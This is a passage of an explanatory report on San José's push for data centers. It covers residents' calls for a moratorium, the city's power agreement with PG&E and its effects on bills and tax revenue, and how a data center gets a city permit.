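# San José's data center approvals and the residents who oppose them

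## Data centers in San José and how the dispute began

San José, California, is a city of almost a million people at the southern end of San Francisco Bay. Since July 2025, its government has worked to make it the West Coast's leading site for data centers, which are buildings full of computer servers. Residents began to object in large numbers in the spring of 2026. By early December, the city had halted data center approvals for three weeks while it finished its development standards. The pause was to end on December 8, when the city council planned to vote on the standards. KQED's *San José Council to Vote on Controversial Data Center Rules*, published the day before the vote, described the council as poised to approve them.

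Many residents wanted more, according to *San Jose Residents Say No to Datacenters* (2026), an article in *The Santa Clara*, Santa Clara University's student newspaper. They called for stricter rules, studies of the projects' combined effects on health and the environment, and a moratorium long enough to complete those studies. Deborah York, who lives in Alviso, the district where the largest projects would be built, said, "Add them together, then study that number, not all these projects separately."

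### What a data center does

The servers in a data center store and process information for people and companies elsewhere. In June 2026, San José's deputy city manager, Manuel Pineda, told the local news site San José Spotlight that banks, medical organizations, and many others use data centers. He said developers do not have to tell the city whether a building will run artificial intelligence, so the city does not know which data centers do.

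San José's planning rules define data centers more narrowly. The city's *Data Center and other Large Energy-Use Projects*, a web page that lists applications and permits, defines a data center as a facility whose main business is renting server space to other companies. A laboratory or chip factory may use as much electricity for its own work, and the city calls it a large energy-use project if it draws about 20 megawatts or more. There is a dispute over whether one of the biggest proposals in the city fits the definition of a data center.

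A data center draws power day and night because customers expect its servers to respond at any hour. Even a brief outage can interrupt the services that depend on it. Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, which the operator must remove, using air or evaporating water, before it damages the equipment. Of the three data centers with city permits, two use air cooling and Microsoft's, in Alviso, will use recycled water.

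Data centers need backup generators large enough to power the whole building when the grid fails. At Great Oaks South, a data center site in south San José, the California Energy Commission's *Adoption Order on Committee Proposed Decision* covers 36 diesel generators of 3.25 megawatts each and three smaller ones, about 118 megawatts in all. Microsoft's plan is unusual because it relies mainly on natural gas. Its filing on CEQAnet, the state's database of environmental reviews, describes 224 gas generators of 0.45 megawatts each, or about 101 megawatts for a site with a maximum load of 99 megawatts. Operators regularly run such engines to test them, so neighbors may breathe some exhaust even in a year without a blackout. Local News Matters' *San Jose's AI data center surge could triple energy demand* (2025), a story by the news organization CalMatters, noted that the engines run only intermittently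 but stand unusually close together in Santa Clara County, which includes San José.

### How much is a megawatt?

A megawatt is one million watts, and 1,000 megawatts make a gigawatt. Comparisons with homes are rough, and the ones in circulation in San José disagree. When the City of San José (2025) announced its agreement with Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local electric utility, it equated 2,000 megawatts with nearly 1.5 million homes, or 750 homes per megawatt. San José Spotlight's *Is Google hiding a data center project in North San Jose?* used 1,000 homes per megawatt. Those two rates give the following ranges:

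| Power | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|
| 20 MW, the usual threshold for a large energy-use project | 15,000 to 20,000 homes |
| 99 MW, the maximum load of several San José data centers | 74,000 to 99,000 homes |
| 1,000 MW | 750,000 to 1 million homes |

Two new transmission lines could triple San José's electrical capacity, according to SJ Economy's *Powering San José's Tech Future* (2025), a post from the city's economic development office. The lines would carry 2,000 megawatts, which implies that existing capacity is about 1,000. A single 99-megawatt data center could therefore use up to a tenth of the city's current capacity. But 99 megawatts is a maximum load, and state forecasters expect data centers to run below the capacity they request.

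The figure of 99 megawatts turns up so often because of how the state regulates backup generators. It treats a data center's generators as a power plant, and the California Energy Commission can exempt a plant of up to 100 megawatts from full state licensing. Microsoft applied for this exemption in Alviso. The Real Deal's *San Jose and Pittsburg tapped for data center development* (2026) loosely described the rule as a state limit that keeps any single data center from exceeding 100 megawatts.

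### Who decides

Mayor Matt Mahan proposes policy to the city council, and he co-wrote the memos that started the process for both the standards and the pause. The council votes on citywide rules and decides what happens on land the city owns. The planning commission advises the council. *San Jose Planning Commission recommends data center standards* (Chu, 2026) reported that the commission asked in November for the power to approve data centers itself. For now, the planning director has that power and holds the hearing on each Special Use Permit, the city permit a data center needs. PG&E owns the grid and connects new customers to it. The California Energy Commission, a state agency, gets involved when a site's backup generators total 50 megawatts or more.

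### The projects, by place

The table follows the city's list as of July 2026 and adds the campus that the real estate company Prologis plans in Alviso. That campus was not on the list because Prologis had not yet applied for a permit; its figures come from Construction Owners' *San Jose Picks Prologis for 400MW Data Center Campus* (2025). The power figure for the Trimble Road site comes from The San Jose Blog's *Two More Data Centers Coming to North San Jose* (2025) and covers two buildings, only one of which appears in the city's entry.

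| Place | Site | Floor area (square feet) | Maximum power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alviso | 1657 Alviso-Milpitas Road (Microsoft) | 397,000 | 99 MW | Approved April 2025, under construction |
| Alviso | City land by the wastewater plant (Prologis) | Four data center buildings, plus factories | 396 MW, plus about 100 MW for the factories | In negotiation with the city |
| Alviso | 5087 Disk Drive (Google) | 483,000 | 250 MW | Under review as a large energy-use project |
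| North San José | 2549 Orchard Parkway | 630,000 | Not on the list | Under review since November 2022 |
| North San José | 350 West Trimble Road (Goodman Group) | 206,000 | 97.3 MW for two buildings | Under review since June 2025 |
| North San José | 1849 Fortune Drive | 522,000 | 91 MW | Approved May 2023 |
| Downtown | 300 South First Street | 238,000 | Not on the list | Under review since October 2024 |
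| Downtown | 323 Terraine Street | 240,000 | Not on the list | Under review since April 2025 |
| Downtown | 180 Park Avenue | 457,000 | Not on the list | Under review since August 2025 |
| South | 5977 Silver Creek Valley Road (Prologis) | 516,000 | 99 MW | Under review since July 2026 |
| South | 127 Great Oaks Boulevard | 579,000 | 99 MW | Approved January 2017 |
| South | 5853 Rue Ferrari | 300,000 | 49 MW | Approved December 2025 as a large energy-use project |

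The three data centers proposed downtown are unusual because they would share their sites with apartment towers, which would have about 1,900 homes in total. The Park Avenue plan would also enlarge a museum, The Tech Interactive. Two of the data centers may not be built, because the applicants at Terraine Street and Park Avenue have asked the city to allow either of two designs, only one of which includes a data center.

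In the south of the city, the case still open is Prologis's proposed data center on Silver Creek Valley Road. Prologis expects the project to take about two years, according to SF YIMBY's *Large Data Center Proposed to Fill Vacant Site*. The company told GovTech that it would pay for a second transmission line on a separate route to make the site less dependent on its generators.

Residents dispute Google's description of its Disk Drive project as research and development. The company has applied to build up to three such facilities. San José Spotlight had experts review the blueprints, which include a substation, three transformers and several generator yards. The experts thought the plans pointed to a data center, but Google denies this. Either way, the site could draw two and a half times as much power as Microsoft's site.

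*Microsoft Begins Construction on Alviso Data Center Campus in San Jose* (Oladimeji, 2026) lists the campus at 48 megawatts, with completion in 2028, but the city's list and the state record, CEQAnet's *San Jose Data Center* (2026), both give a maximum of 99 megawatts. The higher figure is the safer one for what the site could draw.

### Why the counts differ

Counts of San José's data centers vary by source and date. In June 2026 Erica Garaffo, who handles large power users for the city manager, gave San José Spotlight the official count of roughly 20 in operation, six under construction and five under review. The city's July list has six under review. The additional one is probably Silver Creek Valley Road, since Prologis applied on July 13 and the other five applications are older. In August, KTVU's *San Jose residents push back on new AI data centers* reported 11 more "either under consideration"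 or in the approval process. That figure appears to be the sum of Garaffo's six and five, which would mean it counts buildings under construction as still awaiting a decision.

On December 4, The Santa Clara reported that ten data centers were under review and linked to the city's list. The city updates that list monthly, so new applications may explain the increase from six in July. But the July version also gives a total of ten if the three approved data centers and Google's project are added to the six under review. The article doesn't break down its figure, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

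The earliest and highest figure comes from an April letter to the council, *Pause All Data Center Proposals to Allow for Community Outreach* (Sierra Club, 2026), in which five local groups cited 34 data centers in the city's "development pipeline". That is three times the official number of projects under construction or review. Adding the 20 operating data centers brings the official total close to 34, so the groups may have counted those too, along with a few early-stage proposals.

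Data centers are hard to count partly because one application can cover several buildings. The three approved applications cover seven buildings, which may be why officials spoke of six data centers under construction when the list has only three permits. The power figures are even less certain, because a company can request power without committing to build. In July 2025, PG&E had requests for nearly 2,000 megawatts from data centers in the San José area, enough for twenty buildings of 99 megawatts. CalMatters reported that data centers had requested 18.7 gigawatts statewide, while regulators expected between 4 and 6 gigawatts of actual demand by 2040.

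York's figure of 1.2 gigawatts for Alviso is also hard to reproduce. The Microsoft, Prologis and Google sites total about 845 megawatts, including factories. Adding Goodman's two buildings, a few miles south, would bring the total to about 940 megawatts. The rest would have to come from Orchard Parkway, for which the city lists no power figure, or from projects not yet on the list.

### Alviso, and why projects gather there

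Alviso is San José's northernmost corner, on the edge of the bay and north of Highway 237. It contains the regional wastewater plant, a power plant called the Los Esteros Energy Center, and a center that purifies recycled water. The 159 acres that Prologis wants belong to the wastewater plant, which bought them around 1998 as a buffer against incompatible neighboring uses. City staff recommended high-tech industry for the land rather than homes or shops.

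Developers are drawn first to the Los Esteros substation, where high-voltage lines meet the local grid. It adjoins Microsoft's site, and the connecting lines are about 0.2 miles long, according to CEQAnet's *Addendum to the San José Data Center Final Environmental Impact Report*. PG&E has committed to supply the Prologis campus with a first 250 megawatts from Los Esteros within 30 to 36 months of a request. It is also expanding the capacity of a substation that serves Alviso by more than 100 megawatts, according to CoStar's *PG&E invests to meet surging demand for Silicon Valley data centers*. The City of San José (2026) announced in March that the developer LS Power would add capacity by building about two miles of new line along Los Esteros Road, part of the pair of projects due by December 2028. Recycled water for cooling is also available nearby, and the city sells it for less than drinking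 water.

Developers are also looking to San José because Santa Clara, its western neighbor, has run short of power for new data centers. Santa Clara already has more than 50. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers in Nvidia's Hometown Stand Empty Awaiting Power* (2025) described two projects there that might sit unused for years. Digital Realty had applied to build one of them in 2019, and six years later it was still an empty shell. Such delays make a city that can offer a delivery date for electricity more attractive to developers.

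Alviso residents are wary of more industry. Angelina Cayabyab, a San José resident who used to work for the regional air district, said in San José Spotlight's *San Jose wants to set standards for data center development* that industrial development already weighs heavily on the area, so the city should study the combined effects of several projects in one place. Residents also worry about the burrowing owls that live near the Prologis site.

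### How the dispute began

The agreement with PG&E, under which the utility is to supply 12 large projects by 2030, drew far less public attention in 2025 than in spring 2026. Attention grew at a council meeting on April 21, 2026, where a line of angry residents used a scheduled policy review to object to the city's plans, according to Local News Matters' *As San José eyes new data centers, residents push back* (2026). Ellina Yin, who leads the civic group Dreaming Collaborative, had gathered more than 800 signatures on a petition for greater transparency. The five groups behind the April letter asked the city to stop processing data center proposals until it had consulted each affected neighborhood.

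Much of the anger was about timing. The council agreed in November 2025 to negotiate exclusively with Prologis over the Alviso land. Five months later, Marcos Espinoza, president of the community group Alviso in Action, said that the city had still not contacted any residents about it. Garaffo answered that there were "currently no official plans to give input on" and that consultation would follow once there were. The city considers a project to begin when a developer files an application, but opponents feared that by then it would be too far along for their views to count.

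### Timeline

- **July 25, 2025:** San José announces its agreement with PG&E.
- **November 2025:** The council picks Prologis to develop the city-owned site in Alviso.
- **March 6, 2026:** Google applies to build at Disk Drive.
- **March 24, 2026:** The city announces its approval of LS Power's transmission projects.
- **April 21, 2026:** Residents protest at the council's policy review.
- **June 10, 2026:** A council committee directs the city manager to write the standards.
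- **June 10, 2026:** Microsoft breaks ground in Alviso, as reported in Hoodline's *Microsoft's Monster Data Hub Finally Breaks Ground In San Jose's Alviso* (2026).
- **July 13, 2026:** Prologis applies to build at Silver Creek Valley Road.
- **August 19, 2026:** The city holds its first listening session, and speakers call for a moratorium.
- **October 15, 2026:** Hundreds attend a meeting at City Hall, according to Gaines (2026), in *San Jose Mayor Mahan defends data center expansion as community expresses concerns*.
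- **October 17, 2026:** Residents and advocates call the draft standards too weak, in a report by Chu (2026), in *San Jose's draft data center development standards fall short*.
- **November 12, 2026:** Mahan and four councilmembers propose the pause, in a memo covered by KQED's *San José Could Pause Data Center Approvals Until New Rules Take Effect*.
- **November 17, 2026:** The council adopts the pause, as reported by Menconi (2026), in *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*.
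- **November 18, 2026:** The planning commission unanimously recommends the standards, with its change about who approves projects.
- **December 5, 2026:** Dozens of residents march for a moratorium, according to Focal News' *San Jose Residents March for Data Center Moratorium* (2026).
- **December 8, 2026:** Scheduled date of the council's vote on the standards and of the end of the pause.

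## The agreement with Pacific Gas and Electric: faster power, bills and city revenue

Prologis expects its data center on Silver Creek Valley Road to take about two years, but getting power to a large site can take nearly twice that long. The utility first studies whether its existing lines and transformers can carry the load. It then designs the connection, orders equipment for it and builds it, and may also have to strengthen substations miles away. *Powering San José*, the city economic development office's page for developers, calls access to power "the critical factor determining project feasibility and timeline."

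*Resolution E-5455* (2026), a draft decision of the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates PG&E, includes the utility's schedule for supplying power to Google's project on Disk Drive. Google asked PG&E for 250 megawatts on March 3, 2025, a year before it applied to the city for a permit. PG&E finished the latest version of its preliminary engineering study that December. It planned to start construction in January 2027 and deliver power in December 2028, three years and nine months after the request. The commission's staff describe the project as a data center, but Google rejects that label.

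Contracts also take time, because PG&E wrote its standard connection rules with the distribution network in mind, the lower-voltage wires that run through neighborhoods and supply most customers. Google would connect directly to the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry power in bulk. PG&E has therefore asked the commission to approve each large data center as an exceptional case. In November 2024 it proposed Electric Rule 30, a general rule for transmission customers. The commission allowed interim use of parts of that rule on July 28, 2025, three days after San José announced its own agreement with PG&E.

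### What the two sides promised

San José had considered setting up its own electric utility because it was frustrated with PG&E's reliability, according to GovTech's *Data Center First to Connect Under San Jose, PG&E Deal*. In the Implementation Agreement, which settled that dispute, PG&E committed to upgrade local equipment on a timetable, with milestones for delivering power to large customers. It was PG&E's first such agreement with a city.

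City Manager Jennifer Maguire described PG&E's promises as "binding commitments for power delivery", but the city's news release announcing the agreement mentions no penalty for delay. Neither does the August 2025 blog post from SJ Economy, which refers only to "performance obligations". The city's strongest leverage may be the option of reviving its plan for a municipal utility.

The city has published less about its own commitments under the agreement. It plans jointly with PG&E and offers developers what it calls "concierge-style support," in which staff help them find sites near available power, introduce them to PG&E's engineers and guide them through permits.

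PG&E also pays for six posts in the city government. Neither the news release nor the blog post mentions them. The arrangement gives the city extra staff at no cost, but it risks conflicts of interest. For example, an employee paid by PG&E might have to judge whether the utility has missed a deadline.

GovTech reported that the agreement set goals for ten initial projects in North San José, downtown and Edenvale, an industrial district in the south. Together they would need 880 megawatts, which the article equated with 80 percent of the city's current energy use. By January 2026 the number of projects had grown, and PG&E was tracking a dozen customers. Across the wider South Bay, PG&E plans for 15 data centers within five years, which would need nearly 1,300 megawatts.

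A developer with a firm timetable still has to wait for power, for up to three years in the case of the Prologis campus in Alviso. The timetable mainly helps the developer schedule construction around a known date and avoid owning an empty building like those in Santa Clara.

### The new lines and substations

Much of the promised power depends on two 1,000-megawatt transmission lines that LS Power is building. The city's page for developers gives mid-2028 as the date for both, while its March 2026 announcement gave a deadline of December 2028. Before the lines can serve customers, PG&E must also build the connecting equipment, which the city calls tap infrastructure.

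PG&E has proposed another $1.5 billion of work to increase capacity in the South Bay. The work would include two new substations in North San José and one in Edenvale. Downtown, PG&E would expand two existing substations and build a new line between them.

Data centers are the main reason the region needs so much equipment. In November 2024, the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, doubled the planned capacity of one of the LS Power lines. It said forecast demand in the San José area had risen from 2,100 megawatts to about 3,400, "mostly driven by the datacenter load". That area appears to be larger than the city, whose own capacity is about 1,000 megawatts. The operator's engineers also found local overloads that the larger line would not fix.

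### The first delivery

Equinix was the first customer to receive power under the agreement. It rents server space to other companies at its site on Great Oaks Boulevard in Edenvale. PG&E and the city celebrated the connection on January 21, 2026. GovTech reported that Equinix was adding 20 megawatts, for a site total of 40, while PG&E (2026) said 40 megawatts were available to the new building, called SV12. These accounts may conflict, and the difference affects the revenue figures below.

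PG&E doubled the capacity of its Santa Teresa substation to supply the site, installing a new transformer and circuits. Carla Peterman, president of PG&E Corporation, said Equinix paid for the upgrades, so other customers did not bear the cost. She did not mention whether Equinix could later get any of the money back, which PG&E's standard rules often allow.

The connection is weak evidence that the agreement speeds up service, although PG&E presented it as proof that the deal works. It came six months after the agreement, but PG&E's account manager for the project said it represented "years of meticulous planning and execution," so most of the work must have come before the agreement. Projects that applied later will be a better test, but few of them could have power before 2028.

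### How more demand could lower bills

PG&E estimates that its customers' bills could fall by 1 to 2 percent for each 1,000 megawatts that new data centers use. The reasoning is that many of a utility's costs, such as maintaining poles, wires and substations, stay the same however much electricity it sells. A new customer that buys a lot of power takes on some of those costs, which leaves less for everyone else to pay.

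PG&E says its grid has room because customers use only 45 percent of its capacity on average. The figure comes from a company release that Barchart reposted as *CPUC Approves Interim Rule for PG&E to Accelerate Grid Connections*. Data centers fit the argument because they draw power at night, when much of the grid is otherwise idle.

As a simplified example, suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and covers those costs by charging every customer the same amount per kilowatt-hour. Data centers then apply to buy another billion kilowatt-hours a year.

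| Case | Fixed costs per year | Kilowatt-hours sold | Fixed cost per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centers | $1 billion | 10 billion | 10 cents |
| They arrive, and the grid needs no upgrades | $1 billion | 11 billion | 9.1 cents |
| They arrive, and upgrades add $100 million a year | $1.1 billion | 11 billion | 10 cents |
| They arrive, and upgrades add $150 million a year | $1.15 billion | 11 billion | 10.5 cents |
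| The utility spends the $100 million a year, but they never arrive | $1.1 billion | 10 billion | 11 cents |

Other customers save money only in the second case, where the data centers pay more toward fixed costs than they add. In the last case, everyone else pays for equipment that nobody needs, which regulators call a stranded cost. Real bills would change less than those in the example because they also cover the electricity itself, and large customers pay different rates from households.

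Under PG&E's estimate, a household that pays $200 a month would save $2 to $4 a month for each 1,000 megawatts. Equinix's extra 20 megawatts would save it 4 to 8 cents. The first ten projects in the agreement, which total 880 megawatts, would save it about $1.75 to $3.50 if they all drew full power. The savings would go to PG&E customers everywhere, so a household in Alviso, next door to the data centers, would save no more than one in Fresno.

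Other changes in rates could easily hide a saving of that size. In November 2026 the commission approved a $456 million interim increase for PG&E. According to Focal News' *California Regulators Approve $456 Million PG&E Rate Hike Despite Consumer Concerns* (2026), it will add about $6 to the average monthly bill from January. A household paying $200 a month would need a 3 percent cut to offset that, which by PG&E's estimate would take 1,500 to 3,000 megawatts of new demand. Residents can't check that estimate by looking at their bills, because a bill that rises might have risen further without the data centers.

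Judging by the same increase, in which $456 million a year adds $6 to a monthly bill, the estimated reduction of $2 to $4 would require roughly $150 million to $300 million a year. Each 1,000 megawatts of data centers would have to contribute that much beyond the cost of serving them. That is plausible where the grid has spare capacity, but San José's part of the grid does not have enough, which is why LS Power and PG&E are building so much.

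Newark-NRS, one of the LS Power lines, will cost about $1 billion, and Google's project would connect directly to it. Electricity customers across most of California will pay up to $102 million for the line in its first year, falling to $41 million by its fortieth, for a total of about $2.8 billion. PG&E's customers will pay only part of that, but the full first-year charge for this one 1,000-megawatt line equals between a third and two thirds of the annual contribution that PG&E's estimate seems to require.

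### Who pays for Google's connection

Google's contract with PG&E shows how regulators are trying to keep such costs off household bills. Google would pay in advance for a switching station on its property and the underground 230-kilovolt lines that connect the site to the grid. It would build some of this equipment itself and hand it over to PG&E. The public estimate for the part Google builds is $64 million to $137 million, and PG&E's own work would cost extra.

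Much of this money is closer to a loan than a payment. Under the usual rules, PG&E refunds what a customer advanced for standard equipment once that customer starts paying for electricity. It doesn't refund the cost of special facilities, which go beyond what standard service needs. PG&E adds the refunded cost to its accounts and recovers it from all its customers, who benefit if the new customer stays and keeps using power.

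The refund can come quickly because PG&E calculates it from the revenue it expects in future years. In a hypothetical example from the commission's draft, a customer advances $50 million and pays $12 million in delivery charges in its first year. Of that $12 million, $5 million goes toward the transmission system and counts as the customer's net revenue. The formula assumes that the $5 million will continue every year indefinitely, so it allows a refund of about $46 million at the end of the first year, about nine times what PG&E has collected toward transmission.

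If this customer closed after three years, PG&E would have refunded $46 million but collected only $15 million in net revenue, leaving other customers to cover the remaining $31 million. If each year's refund were capped at that year's net revenue, PG&E would have refunded only $15 million, and the departing customer would not get back the other $35 million.

The Public Advocates Office, which represents customers within the commission, objected to Google's contract for this reason in January 2026. It asked the commission to limit each year's refund to 75 percent of net revenue and to extend the refund period from 10 to 15 years. PG&E replied that the standard formula was long established and that the contract already protected other customers if Google's demand fell short.

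The commission had already rejected PG&E's approach twice in San José. In October 2025 it approved service for STACK Infrastructure's 90-megawatt data center, at an estimated cost of $85.9 million, according to Energy Central's *CPUC Voting Meeting Results from October 30, 2025* (2025). STACK's contract capped its total refund at around $50 million, according to the law firm Downey Brand's *California Public Utilities Commission stretches out the reimbursement period*. The commission added the annual limit of 75 percent of net revenue. The CPUC's *Resolution E-5439* (2026), adopted on January 15, imposed the same limit on Microsoft's 90-megawatt connection.

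### The larger cost is the network

Google's 250-megawatt connection depends on the Newark-NRS line and more than ten other significant grid upgrades in the South Bay. Many of those are likely to cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, according to the draft. The refundable part of Google's advance is probably less than $80 million, so refunding it more slowly would do little to protect customers from the cost of the network.

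The draft offers two rough ways to calculate Google's share of the new line's cost. Google would use a quarter of the line's capacity, which suggests a share of $250 million out of $1 billion. Google also accounts for about a fifth of the growth in the area's forecast demand, and a fifth of $813 million, the cap on LS Power's part of the cost, is about $163 million. Both figures leave out the other upgrades.

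PG&E argued that Google should not have to pay any share of the line because the grid operator had planned it before Google asked for service, LS Power would build it anyway, and thousands of homes and businesses would benefit. PG&E is right that Google alone did not cause the project. But the operator doubled the line's capacity mostly because of data centers, so as a group they are responsible for much of its size. If each data center could avoid paying by arguing that the line would be built anyway, none would pay for it in advance.

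The draft would leave that argument to the Rule 30 case. It would require PG&E and Google to follow the commission's decision on network costs in that case and amend their contract to match. Until then, it would limit Google's annual refund to 100 percent of net revenue, over 15 years. This limit is looser than those for STACK and Microsoft because the Rule 30 decision is supposed to address network costs directly.

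It would also cap refunds for the cost of the equipment Google builds. The public would not see the full terms. A company called Imel Enterprises asked for a redacted copy of the contract, but the draft would refuse the request on confidentiality grounds.

PG&E had wanted a decision by June 1, 2026. The CPUC's *Public Agenda 3586* (2026) instead listed the draft for a vote on September 3, and *Public Agenda 3587* (2026) listed it again for September 17. The draft's terms therefore remained proposals until at least September 17.

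In the Rule 30 case, the consumer group TURN has argued that existing customers need more protection, citing the commission's findings about STACK. PG&E filed its reply in May 2026. PG&E's position on network costs matters for the promise about bills, because the more of those costs data centers avoid, the less their business can lower other customers' rates.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of state laws that requires regulators to create new rate structures for data centers (Lutz, 2026, *Newsom vetoes bill to create California PUC inspector general*). The package is meant to make data centers pay for the infrastructure that serves them and cover a larger share of wildfire costs (Lawrence, 2026, *California tightens oversight of data center energy use, grid costs*). How much it protects households will depend on the rates regulators set.

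PG&E's estimate of 1 to 2 percent is therefore possible, but it depends on decisions regulators had not yet made when the city began repeating it. The estimate is most believable for a project like Equinix's, if the company pays the full cost of its upgrades. It is least certain for projects like Google's, which need large additions to the regional network.

### How much the city would earn

San José argues for data centers more on the basis of tax revenue than electricity bills. In July 2025 the city estimated that each project would bring in $3.4 million to $6.8 million a year in utility and property taxes for its general fund, which pays for services such as police and libraries. A city memo that year estimated $3.5 million to $6.4 million for a 99-megawatt data center. Mayor Mahan then put Equinix's contribution at about $2.5 million a year, although its site is much smaller.

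Dividing by megawatts makes the estimates easier to compare:

| Estimate | Revenue per year | Power | Revenue per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| City memo | $3.5 million to $6.4 million | 99 MW | $35,000 to $65,000 |
| City news release | $3.4 million to $6.8 million | 99 MW (assumed) | $34,000 to $69,000 |
| Equinix, new power only | $2.5 million | 20 MW | $125,000 |
| Equinix, whole supply | $2.5 million | 40 MW | $62,500 |

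Equinix will pay about twice the city's highest estimates per megawatt if the $2.5 million comes from 20 megawatts, or an amount near the top of the city's range if it comes from 40. GovTech called the money additional revenue and mentioned it alongside the extra 20 megawatts. But Mahan said "this data center" would generate it, and PG&E gives that building 40 megawatts. The 40-megawatt reading is more likely because it removes most of the gap with the city's estimates.

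Other differences could explain the rest. Property tax depends on the value of the building and its equipment, which varies by operator. Mahan also called the $2.5 million "net revenue" without saying what the city had subtracted, while the city described its earlier range as taxes.

San José taxes electricity at 5 percent of the bill, so a data center with a large permit may not pay much utility tax if it buys little power. At an illustrative price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 99-megawatt site running at an average of 70 percent of its maximum would use about 607 million kilowatt-hours a year and pay $4.6 million in utility tax. At 40 percent, it would pay $2.6 million. The city's range is therefore reasonable for a busy data center but could be too high for one that fills up slowly.

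These sums are useful to the city but small relative to its budget. San José's general fund is more than $1.5 billion a year, so even $6.8 million is less than half a percent of it. Equinix's $2.5 million would pay for 12 police officers, according to the mayor. At the memo's rates, all 880 megawatts in the first ten projects would bring in about $31 million to $57 million a year, or roughly 2 to 4 percent of the general fund. That would help a city that was expecting a budget shortfall, but the money would arrive over several years and only if the companies build everything they have planned.

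PG&E has advertised much larger benefits, predicting that its 15 South Bay data centers will create 25,000 jobs and generate $227 million in property taxes and $390 million in sales taxes. GovTech, which reported the forecast, does not specify whether the taxes are annual. If they are, property tax alone would average $15 million per data center, more than twice the city's highest estimate for property and utility taxes combined. The forecast may cover several years, and it probably includes money for the county, schools and other agencies, which share property tax with the city.

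The figure of 25,000 jobs works out at nearly 1,700 per data center, but a finished data center usually employs dozens of people, or occasionally a few hundred. Most of the jobs must therefore be in construction or at other businesses, and the construction jobs will end when the buildings are complete. The factories that Prologis plans beside its data centers in Alviso may provide more permanent jobs than the data centers.

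## How a data center gets a city permit, and whether approvals are fast-tracked

A data center needs a city permit before it brings San José much of that revenue, and the agreement with PG&E does not provide one. In April 2026 Garaffo told San José Spotlight that data centers do not receive "pre-approval or a fast-track for approval" and must meet the same requirements as any other project. Yin, the organizer of the petition for transparency, said many residents felt blindsided by the pace of the city's plans. Readers can check both accounts against the permit rules and the dates of past applications.

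### From zoning to building permit

Zoning determines which permit a project needs. San José's municipal code chapter *Industrial Zoning Districts* requires a Special Use Permit for a data center in all five industrial zones. In the zone the city reserves for dense workplaces near transit, a data center can only go into an existing building.

Another chapter, the City of San José's *Administration and Permits*, sets out most of the later steps. The landowner, or a tenant with a long lease on the whole site, files an application with the planning director and pays the fees. The director has 30 days to tell the applicant if anything is missing. If the director misses that deadline, the application counts as complete and can go to a hearing. City staff decide what environmental review CEQA requires, but the California Energy Commission may take over that review when a site has large backup generators.

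The city must mail a notice to owners and occupants within 300 feet of the property at least ten days before the hearing. The director can widen that radius. Anyone else can request a notice by giving the director stamped, self-addressed envelopes, with a separate request for each application. Under its outreach policy, the city also has a sign put up at the site, and staff post their report online. The decision stands even if the city fails to mail a notice or a neighbor never receives it.

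The planning director or a deputy then holds the hearing and can refuse the permit, grant it with conditions, or approve a substantially different plan. To grant it, the director must make a series of findings:

- The project is consistent with the general plan, which is the city's long-term plan for land use, and with the zoning code and council policies.
- It will not harm the health, safety or welfare of people nearby, or the value of their property.
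- The site is large enough and has adequate roads and services.
- Noise, odor and other environmental effects will be acceptable for adjacent properties, even if they are too small to count as significant under CEQA.
- The project complies with the airport land use plan, where one applies.

The director must deny the permit if the evidence does not support every finding. None of the findings mentions electricity demand or cumulative impact. To deny a data center for either reason, the director would have to rely on a broader finding, such as the one on public welfare.

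The council, instead of the director, makes the first decision on a project if it needs an environmental impact report and the developer has left out any measure that the draft report identifies as necessary to make the effects less than significant. A developer can keep the decision with the director by including all those measures.

The permit's conditions also bind later owners, and the city can revoke the permit if an owner violates them or creates a nuisance. The permit normally expires after two years if the owner has not started work, but the director can extend it twice, by up to a year each time.

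Only the applicant and owners or tenants of property within 1,000 feet can appeal, for a fee. The planning commission hears the case from the beginning, and its decision is final. If opponents appeal both the permit and the environmental review, the case goes to the city council. Appeals are due within ten calendar days after the city mails its decision to the applicant, but the code does not require the city to mail a copy to neighbors. A tenant 800 feet away can appeal but might not receive the hearing notice or the decision.

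Once the permit takes effect, the developer applies for a building permit. City staff then check the construction plans against the planning approval and the building and fire codes. Diesel generators also need a permit from the regional air district. Microsoft's approval for one diesel generator and two fire pumps appeared on CEQAnet in May 2026, 13 months after the city approved the campus.

### Why the city's list shows several kinds of permit

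The City of San José states on its project list that data centers need a Special Use Permit and go before the planning director, but only two of the nine data centers on the July 2026 list fit that description.

| Permit | Who normally decides first | Who hears an appeal | Projects on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Use Permit | Planning director | Planning commission | Great Oaks Boulevard, Silver Creek Valley Road |
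| Conditional Use Permit | Planning commission | City council | Microsoft in Alviso, Orchard Parkway, Trimble Road |
| Planned Development Permit | Planning director | Planning commission | Fortune Drive and the three downtown projects |
| Site Development Permit | Planning director | Planning commission | Disk Drive and Rue Ferrari, both large energy-use projects |

A Special Use Permit and a Conditional Use Permit require almost identical findings, except that only the Special Use Permit requires one about airports. The main difference is who decides. A Conditional Use Permit goes straight to the planning commission, and the council can hear an appeal.

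The zoning rule for data centers does not appear to have changed. An older copy of City of San José's *Industrial Zoning Districts*, from 2014 or later, required a Special Use Permit in all five zones, as did an ordinance that the City of San José (2022) drew up in February 2022 and the code in December 2026. An earlier rule therefore cannot explain why three projects have Conditional Use Permits, unless the city changed the rule and changed it back between those dates.

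A more likely explanation is that other parts of those projects need a Conditional Use Permit. The code requires one for utility facilities, private power plants, and backup generators that exceed the city's noise and air standards. When a project needs two permits, the city can process them together under the hearing procedure for the higher-ranking one, here the Conditional Use Permit. All three projects include an electrical substation. By contrast, Equinix needed only a Special Use Permit on Great Oaks Boulevard, and its substation was to go on PG&E's land nearby, according to the City of San José's *Equinix Data Centers (SV-12, SV-13, & SV-14)*.

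Prologis's application for Silver Creek Valley Road does not fit this explanation, because it includes an on-site substation but is for a Special Use Permit. All three Conditional Use Permit files have 2023 numbers, although the filing dates on the list range from 2019 to 2025. Planning staff may have read the rules differently around 2023, but the city has not published a reason.

### Data centers beside apartments downtown

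The three downtown applications are for Planned Development Permits, which cover both the use of a site and its design. The city issues them only for land in a planned development district, which requires a rezoning ordinance from the council. That is probably why STACK's project on Fortune Drive went to the council as well. The planning commission backed it unanimously in the spring of 2023, and the council had the final say on May 9, according to Local News Matters' *Proposed data center spurs North San Jose growth* (2023).

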